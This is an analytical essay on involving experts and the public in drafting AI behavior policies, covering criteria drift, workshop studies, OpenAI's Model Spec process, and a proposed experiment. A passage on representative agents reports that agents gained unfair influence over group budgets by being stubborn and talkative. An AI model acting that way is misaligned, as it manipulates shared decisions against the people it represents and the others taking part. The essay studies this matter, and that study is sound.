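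In the other anecdote, the close-knit friends considered a "gaslighting" bot. Gaslighting means making people doubt their own perceptions or feelings. The idea may have sounded funny as a proposal, but when members read the replies, they found them "in general invalidating of ones feelings" and hesitated to approve the task. The paper presents this as a group deciding against deployment, but the participant it quotes mentions only hesitation.

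Each story comes from one person's answer to a survey at the end of the study, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. They show that testing can lead people to accept an idea as well as reject it. A researcher who recorded only rejections would count the gaslighting bot and miss the religion task, even though the replies may have changed more people's minds about the religion task.

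### Criteria drift

Earlier evidence that people revise their standards when they see outputs comes from software development. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied nine practitioners who used language models in commercial products. Participants used the tool EvalGen to build automatic checks for a model that picked out named entities, such as companies, from tweets. They chose criteria for a good output and graded a sample of outputs as good or bad.

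The researchers noticed that people needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them discover their criteria. They called this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how often the model included other words, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

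That second form is a reason for caution about treating drift as progress. The two participants may have realized that their original standard was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The difference hardly matters for tweets, but it would matter if clinicians read a dozen replies that left out a crisis line and then changed their rule from "always give a suicidal user a crisis line" to "usually". Someone counting edits would record that change as a success of testing.

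The rate of change in this study also depends on the choice of measure. Five participants wanted new criteria, but only three reopened the tool to revise their criteria and checks. EvalGen made this inconvenient because people couldn't add a criterion while grading. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their previous grades. People who can see their earlier grades may hide a change of mind in this way.

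Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even if people graded for longer, because the criteria depend on the outputs people happen to see. They compare this to courts, where new cases keep raising questions about old standards. If they are right, the number of edits in a session depends heavily on when the session ends.

Later work has mostly built on the idea of criteria drift without testing it again. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering automatic scoring, cites it as a reason not to make users state all their criteria in advance. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) tracked how people edited their criteria and found that some edits made the criteria more specific and others made them broader. Simply counting the edits would not distinguish between the two.

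### A later test with dietitians and teachers

A more structured study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), separated the criteria people wrote before seeing model outputs from those they wrote after. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had used the services of a nutrition professional or a tutor. Each worked through three prompts, such as a request for dietary advice for Crohn's disease. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone, then read three replies from different models and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria or adding more.

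Participants wrote about as many new or refined criteria after seeing the replies as they had written before. The subject matter also shifted. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand when they had only the prompts, but they wrote an average of 4.2 after seeing the replies. They wrote fewer new criteria about asking the user follow-up questions (0.6, down from 2.6), though they didn't necessarily abandon their earlier ones.

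Some additions corrected a fault in a reply. When a reply on weight loss recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, she added a criterion to exclude the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other additions described something a reply already did well. Another dietitian read a reply that opened by saying the product was a poor choice, and she wrote that answers should say right away whether a food is ideal. Such a criterion might preserve good behavior if the model changes, but adding it to a behavior policy might not change any of the current model's replies.

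Experts, lay users and language models all wrote more similar criteria after seeing the same replies. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they observed criteria drift or overfitting, meaning adapting the criteria too closely to a few examples. They can't tell from this study because everyone saw the replies after writing their first criteria, and the researchers explicitly asked them to refine or add criteria. The dietitians might also have thought of readability if they had been given another 15 minutes and no replies. The replies came from models that had never received the participants' criteria, so nobody found out what effect their own criteria would have.

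Separate evidence suggests that people can't easily predict what they will like in a reply. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed data from 1,396 people who had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, and then scored replies from 21 models. Features not covered by the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal language, predicted the scores at least as well as text features chosen to represent the seven qualities. People's written feedback was a better guide to their preferences. Those who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation.

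This suggests that people who draft rules without seeing model replies will leave out things they care about, such as length. But the participants weren't writing rules, and the analysis is correlational. Their stated priorities also matched their preferences to some extent, since people who said they valued a quality tended to prefer models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

### The WhatsApp administrators

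*Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) comes close to covering the missing step, since it deals with both writing rules for WhatsApp groups and having an AI enforce them. The researchers interviewed 20 administrators in India, whose groups ranged from families to large university classes. In the first part of the study, each administrator asked Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, to draft rules for a group and then revised the draft.

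The administrators made many changes. One who ran a neighborhood group exempted local residents from a complete ban on business promotions. Another removed a rule about permanently expelling members, because the members were all good friends. A third deleted a rule telling relatives to "support each other through thick and thin", which he thought was obvious in a family. These edits to model-written text show that people correct a generic draft, but they don't show whether people revise a rule after a model has applied it.

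In the second part, the researchers showed administrators mock-ups of enforcement, in which an imagined assistant reported problematic messages, warned offenders and suggested new rules. No administrator shared real group messages, and Meta AI didn't apply anyone's rules, so the administrators could only predict what they would do. One said that frequent unwelcome posts of one kind might call for a new rule or a separate group. Another thought reports could show whether existing rules were too strict. Few of those who liked the idea of weekly summaries planned to use them actively, so the administrators' predictions may overstate how often real reports would lead to changes.

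The study contains one revision that followed a real event. The administrator of a group for buying beauty products had casually added an account with a foreign phone number, which then posted a long message with a link. Members worried about their order data, and she removed the account and banned non-Indian numbers. Her rule would also exclude a genuine customer who lives abroad, which she might have noticed if she had tried it on a few other cases.

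### The missing comparison

To isolate how seeing outputs affects drafts, a study needs to compare two groups that differ only in whether they see what the model writes. None of the three main studies of collaborative rule-writing made this comparison. Feng and colleagues gave every group a policy-informed model, the PolicyCraft students never saw a model apply their rules, and Botender's field study had no comparison group.

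In the PolicyPad sessions, six of the eight expert groups checked the model's replies for judgmental language, six checked whether it asked for necessary information, and all eight checked its disclaimers. Feng and colleagues report that the experts could see clear improvements after editing. But lawyers and therapists already know about disclaimers, and they might have written the same rules from the users' messages alone.

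As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to draft a behavior policy with or without seeing its effects. *iRULER* (2026) comes close in a neighboring field. It randomly assigned 36 people, 12 per condition, to write scoring rubrics for advertisements and student speeches with one of three kinds of AI feedback. Every condition included feedback on the rubric itself, such as whether its levels were distinct. A separate part of the study let people apply their rubric to a piece of writing and then revise the rubric, which is much closer to policy prototyping, but that part had no comparison group.

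Even with careful measurements, a before-and-after study of one group wouldn't be enough to show that seeing outputs caused a change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that people's standards for judging AI-generated research ideas shifted between two waves of rating. If clinicians change their verdicts between the start and end of a workshop, some might have done so after an hour of conversation with colleagues, even without seeing any model outputs.

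### A design that would answer the question

The following experiment uses groups of three and would fit in a session of about 90 minutes. Each case is a single user message, because a longer conversation would show the comparison groups a chatbot's replies.

1. Each participant privately answers questions about ten cases, such as "Should the model explain the eviction notice before asking where the tenant lives?" Asking about the model's actions in words avoids showing anyone a reply.
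2. Every group reads the same five further cases and spends 25 minutes writing a first draft without a model.
3. The researchers save the drafts and randomly assign each group to one of two conditions. For the next 30 minutes, half the groups revise while reading a model's replies under their current draft. The others revise for the same time, with the same editor and messages but no replies.
4. Everyone answers the private questions again without seeing their earlier answers. Each group also decides whether it would give its draft to a developer.
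5. The comparison groups now see replies produced under their final drafts and decide again. The share that withdraw their approval measures how often outputs stop a draft that looked good on paper.
6. Outside practitioners, who don't know which groups saw replies, judge how the first and final drafts perform on held-out cases.

Waiting for the model and reading its replies should count toward the 30 minutes, since they take up time in a real workshop too. Neither condition should include automatic rule proposals, because it would then be impossible to tell whether the replies or the proposals had helped. Both conditions should let people write their own extra messages, since otherwise only the groups with a model would be exploring new situations.

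The comparison groups provide the baseline rate of changed verdicts. If participants who saw outputs reverse 20% of their verdicts and the others reverse 12%, the outputs account for about eight percentage points. Researchers should also record the direction of each reversal to see whether people become stricter or more tolerant toward the model.

Before counting edits, the researchers need to define them, for example by treating all the changes to one rule between two saved versions as a single edit, ignoring spelling. To find out whether an edit helped, they can undo it in the final draft and have the practitioners compare pairs of replies to the held-out cases, produced with and without the edit. The researchers should report how many edits improved the replies, how many made them worse and how many made no visible difference. Judging four randomly chosen edits per group on ten cases,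 with three pairs of replies per case, takes 120 comparisons, or an hour per group at 30 seconds each.

The main obstacle is the number of groups. Members of a group influence one another, so each group counts as one observation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two conditions, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of groups needed in each condition is roughly

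*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting a large difference (0.8 standard deviations) requires about 25 groups per condition, or 150 people in all. Detecting a medium difference (0.5) requires about 63 groups per condition, or 378 people. An experiment the size of the PolicyPad study, with eight groups split between two conditions, could reliably detect only a difference of two standard deviations or more. Having people draft alone would cut the 150 participants to 50, but it would leave out the discussion that is supposed to make workshops useful.

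With more money, the researchers could add a third condition in which groups read replies from the same model without their draft in its prompt. Some people have never seen how a chatbot answers a frightened tenant, and they might learn as much from an ordinary reply as from one that follows their rules. If the third condition did as well as the first, organizers could print a few replies beforehand instead of using special software.

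The main result should be how well the drafts do on the held-out cases rather than the number of edits, because groups that see replies will almost certainly make more edits. If their drafts do no better on new messages than the comparison groups' drafts, the extra edits probably only fitted the rules to five familiar cases.

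## Taking a workshop draft into a deployed model

Even a well-tested draft has no effect on the public until a developer adopts it. Someone has to fit it into the model's existing rules, rewrite it, get approval from lawyers and product staff, put it into the model and test the result. Any of these steps can change a rule without the drafters noticing, because they are usually no longer involved by then.

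### When to hold the workshop

Feng and colleagues place workshops in the middle of a model's development. The developer first trains the model to follow instructions, improves its replies with human feedback, adds basic guardrails and runs automated red-teaming, in which software tries to provoke bad behavior. Participants then test a model that behaves much like the one the public will use. With a less finished model, they might spend the session writing rules against faults that ordinary training would soon remove.

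The workshop should come before the steps that need a written policy or benefit from one. Deliberative alignment, for example, trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Manual red-teamers also work better if they know what counts as a violation. These steps take a lot of money and labor, so it makes sense to find gaps and contradictions in the policy first. Feng and colleagues also suggest holding workshops regularly, with topics drawn from usage data, because developers keep revising their policies.

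Because training happens after the workshop, participants never see the trained model. A short second session, in which they read its replies to their old cases, would fix this.

### From a rough rule to a published one

Suppose a developer wants to adopt the tenant rule from the constructed example. Under this rule, if the user has only days to act or could lose their home, the model should explain a legal document before asking for the user's location. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how one company handles its rules and gives a fair idea of the decisions involved.

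The model's developer has to decide how much authority to give the rule. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from defaults, which they can. If the tenant rule is a default, a court that builds a chatbot for booking hearings can tell it to talk only about bookings, but if it is a hard rule, the chatbot has to explain eviction notices too. Workshop participants can spare the developer some guesswork by marking which of their rules a business may switch off.

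The developer also has to look for existing rules that overlap or conflict with the new one. The tenant rule could clash with a rule to gather the facts before giving legal information. OpenAI tries to point out such conflicts and explain how to resolve them. For instance, its rule against lying mentions the rule about being warm and says the model should be polite but not tell white lies.

The next step is rewriting. OpenAI calls much of this work "translation", which means making existing work on behavior and safety simpler and more consistent while keeping its intent. It is easy to lose that intent. If an editor shortened "has only days to act or could lose their home" to "is in distress", a calm tenant with three days left would no longer get the explanation. Running both wordings on the group's cases would reveal this. The cases can also serve as examples in the finished document, since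 the Model Spec illustrates its rules with short prompts, usually followed by one reply that complies and one that doesn't. The tenant's message would make a good example, with the reply that only asks for a location as the violation.

Legal, policy, product and communications staff at OpenAI comment on changes, and people from across the company approve the final text. A lawyer reviewing the tenant rule might worry that an explanation could be wrong in some states and ask for a longer disclaimer. The disclaimer could push the advice to call legal aid today to the bottom of the reply, so the developer should also rerun the cases after legal edits.

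Some of what a group wants may belong outside the behavior policy. A notice that chats aren't confidential might work better on the screen, before the user types anything. Experts can advise on such features too. OpenAI asked mental health professionals when ChatGPT should create safety summaries and how long the model should take earlier context into account. A group can't test these choices by editing a system prompt.

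Next, the developer chooses between prompting and training. It can add a rule to a system prompt, or remove one, in a day. Training takes longer, but a trained rule doesn't take up space in every prompt and applies even when businesses write their own prompts. OpenAI usually aims for its Model Spec to describe behavior zero to three months ahead, so the model may not yet follow a newly published rule. OpenAI also warns that training can accidentally teach behavior that contradicts the Spec, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. These are further reasons to repeat the held-out tests after training.

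Rules also go out of date. OpenAI used to advise models to show their work before answering calculation problems, but its newer models learn to do this in training. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company retired much of its detailed style guidance and reorganized its Model Spec around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made the change because models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

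This change affects workshops because experts may write detailed rules about a model's manner. For example, one PolicyPad group's rule about when to paraphrase a user may no longer fit in a document like this. A company building a mental health chatbot could still put the rule in its own system prompt, and OpenAI could use the group's cases to check whether a model with only general values replies as clinicians would want.

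### OpenAI's survey of 1,000 people

In 2025 OpenAI collected public opinions and used them to edit its Model Spec. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

Participants judged outputs rather than rules, each reviewing five to 20 prompts on subjects where people may reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt they ranked four replies, explained the ranking, scored some grading criteria and wrote their own. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content,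 and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is only rough evidence that people approve of the Spec. Four replies make six pairs, so if the figure counts pairs, a typical participant disagreed with the model about the order of roughly one pair, and random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI also points out that the model's earlier training used data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text.

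OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. Reading everything by hand doesn't scale well, but it let the researcher infer from one conversation that people would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

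OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and did not adopt all of the public's preferences. OwnYourAI's summary of the project, *Collective alignment* (2025), gives the wording of one adopted change. The Spec already allowed general persuasive political content, and the change clarifies that this means content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass individual targeting. OpenAI postponed another popular request, erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research and product work.

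There is a good argument for refusing the request for tailored content, which is that a person who ranks four replies to one prompt sees a useful campaign message but can't see the effect of a million such messages. But the participants never got to consider that argument, and OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them. In a few workshops at this point, some of them could have seen the proposed wording, the replies it produced and the argument against their request.

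### OpenAI's consultation of clinicians

The other large consultation had a more visible effect on a deployed model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped over several months. They came from a network of almost 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Those who helped wrote ideal replies, analyzed and rated the model's replies, or gave general advice, so they worked mostly on outputs. OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions and policies.

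OpenAI edited the Model Spec to make four existing goals more explicit. The model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely and with empathy to signs of delusion or mania, and watch for indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also retrained the model and, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), released the update on October 3, 2025.

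Clinicians then compared more than 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and from older models. Relative to GPT-4o, they found 39% fewer undesired replies about severe mental health symptoms, 42% fewer about emotional reliance on AI, and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. GPT-4o is a different model, so these figures combine the effect of the consultation with the effects of other differences between the models. OpenAI's automated tests isolate the effect of the consultation better because they compared the update with the previous GPT-5. Compliance on difficult mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92%. But the tests measured compliance with the same detailed guides that OpenAI used to teach the model, so a large gain was likely. OpenAI doesn't list any advice it declined, so it's hard to tell how much influence the clinicians had when they disagreed with the company.

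The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. They reached the same conclusion about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If *a* is the chance that two clinicians agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that three all agree is

(3*a* − 1) / 2

This gives about 57% to 66%, so a workshop of three such clinicians would split on more than a third of the replies. The replies were about unusually difficult conversations, so a group would agree more often on ordinary ones. Still, a developer that hears from only one group of three will often get a majority opinion that another group would reverse.

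### Running many small groups

The simplest way to involve more people is to hold many workshops in parallel. Feng and colleagues suggest holding them with groups of people whose lives a model affects, such as parents worried about their children's AI companions or workers whose employers expect them to use AI. The developer could then combine these groups' drafts with drafts from experts and from groups in other countries.

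Small groups keep the discussion that makes workshops useful, but running many of them produces many drafts. The eight PolicyPad groups wrote about 132 rules, or 16 or 17 each. At that rate, 50 groups would write more than 800, many of them near-duplicates and some contradictory. A model can sort the rules by subject, but it could also merge two that differ in one important word. It would be safer to merge rules only after testing both on the same cases and finding no important difference in the replies.

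In a tiered assembly, local groups send their conclusions to a regional or international assembly, which produces the final recommendations. The higher assembly is responsible for settling conflicts between groups, and its members can ask for reasons. But each level may work from a shorter summary than the level below it, and the cases may be left out. A local group should therefore send its disputed cases, the replies and the minority's reasons along with its rules.

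Online voting can reach far more people than a workshop can. Feng and colleagues recommend tools like Polis for combining drafts, though they think people working at different times rarely uncover disagreements as rich as those in a live discussion. Voters who see only a rule also can't tell what it will do, which was a problem in Collective Constitutional AI. A developer could instead ask them to choose between two replies, one produced under each version of a disputed rule. Small groups would draft the rules, and the wider public would decide the few questions the groups couldn't settle.

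### Agents that represent people

A newer proposal is to have AI agents take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which an agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another model writes a policy and revises it after each round.

The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, first had agents representing simulated people draft written policies for governing swarms of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a budget among four AI safety priorities instead. On the topic of privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance,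 less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

The experiment with human participants therefore concerns budgets rather than rules for model behavior, and the abandoned first attempt may be more informative for rule-writing. It suggests that agents, like people, easily agree on general text, so anyone using them to draft a behavior policy should make them argue about specific replies.

In the main experiment, 746 US adults each tried three processes in random order. In one, they discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the representative agent and 6.1 for the single model.

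Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The table gives each process's advantage over the single model in standard deviations, with shares calculated from these rounded numbers.

| Measure | Representative agent | Direct participation | Share of gap recovered |
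|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 83% |

No participant discussed the budget with another human, so the experiment doesn't compare agents with a workshop. The people the researchers asked were evenly split on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans. Satisfaction also doesn't measure whether the budgets were any good.

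A separate experiment tested what gives an agent influence, using 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people. The researchers compared the budget each simulated person wanted with the group's final budget:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*wanted*ᵢ − *final*ᵢ|

If someone wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. Agents got results closer to what their person wanted when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated preferences as numbers or spoke later. Of the five models tested, Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence and Mistral Large the least. A participant who knows to ask for a stubborn, talkative agent could therefore get more than a fair share. In the human study, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

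People who sent an agent also changed their own minds less. Their preferred budgets moved by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 when they took part directly. The difference is small, but policy prototyping depends on people reading a reply and reconsidering. Agents might be more useful for finding cases that the people they represent would care about and could then judge themselves.

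### Participants advise but do not decide

The most serious objection is that the developer keeps all the power. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes in the Spec since 2024, through feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather democratic input. But only people at the company approve changes. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt proposals about rules with higher authority. The public therefore had more influence over defaults, which users can often change themselves, than over the limits they can't change.

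Developers can reply that they are responsible for the harm their models do and that a survey or workshop has no mandate to make them take a risk. That is a reasonable argument for letting them veto proposals, but not for letting them do so without explanation. A developer could promise in advance to answer every proposal publicly by a set date, and let the drafters attach a dissent if they think the final wording defeats the purpose of their rule. Outsiders could also run the sessions, which would at least keep the company from choosing both the questions and the participants. Feng and colleagues suggest nonprofits and national AI safety institutes for this role.

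### A few experts cannot speak for all users

Nearly all the PolicyPad participants worked in the United States, so Feng and colleagues say future work should compare the drafts with the views of experts elsewhere before anyone uses the drafts in a model with users around the world. For example, a rule that sends people to an American crisis line would not help someone in Kenya.

Experts are still the right people to ask about what can go wrong. Many users don't know that a court can obtain their chats, so a vote among users would not have raised that risk. But expertise doesn't entitle experts to settle questions of value, such as whether a person facing an eight-month wait should get a treatment exercise. Clinicians can describe the risks of each answer, and people who have been on such waiting lists can help decide which risks are worth taking.

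### Sessions cost time and money

Paying PolicyPad's participants cost $3,300 for eight sessions. Fifty groups of three would cost $22,500 at the same rate per person, and someone would also have to recruit participants, facilitate the sessions and merge the drafts. This is little for a large AI company but a lot for a community organization. The experts' time may be a tighter limit than money, since a policy needs new sessions as models and users change.

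Feng and colleagues suggest that professional bodies such as the American Psychological Association hold sessions at conferences, and that local chapters meet more regularly. This would make recruiting cheaper and give experts an ongoing role. But a professional body also protects its members' interests, so a developer should also ask users about the resulting rules.

### Experts may help to build their own replacement

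A therapist who teaches a model to respond as therapists do may help create a cheaper competitor. Feng and colleagues reply that workshops also give experts a say in how AI affects their work. Several groups used the workshops to write rules that keep the model from imitating a professional. These rules help only if the developer adopts them, and it may have a commercial reason not to.

Such rules can also keep users from getting help they need. One way to test a rule that refers people to a therapist is to ask whether the experts would keep it for someone who can't get an appointment.

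The risk that experts will be replaced also depends on what they produce. A rule about when to call for human help reveals little of a therapist's skill, but the ideal replies that some of OpenAI's clinicians wrote are much closer to a therapist's actual work. Before a session, the organizer should tell participants whether the developer may train on their edited replies and recordings, and let them contribute only rules if they prefer.

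### What a developer could publish

A list of the experts consulted shows only that the developer asked. To show that their input had an effect, it could publish a record for each proposed rule:

- the participants' wording and the final wording, with the reason for every change in meaning
- the decision to adopt, postpone or decline the rule, and who made it
- the model's replies to the same held-out cases before and after the change
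- the drafters' opinion of the final rule and of the trained model's replies
- the date when the rule reached the public model, and the date of the next review

OpenAI has published parts of such a record, including the survey data and the reasons for declining some requests. For the tenant rule, an entry might show that legal staff added a sentence about state law, that the model explained the notice in 27 of 30 test replies, up from 4, and that two of the three drafters approved the result.

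Even that entry wouldn't prove that the workshop caused the improvement, because a new model might have explained the notice anyway. If the rule is in the system prompt, the developer can easily check by removing it and regenerating the replies. If the developer trained the model on the rule, checking would require training a second copy without the rule, which is probably worthwhile only for a small model or a group of important rules.
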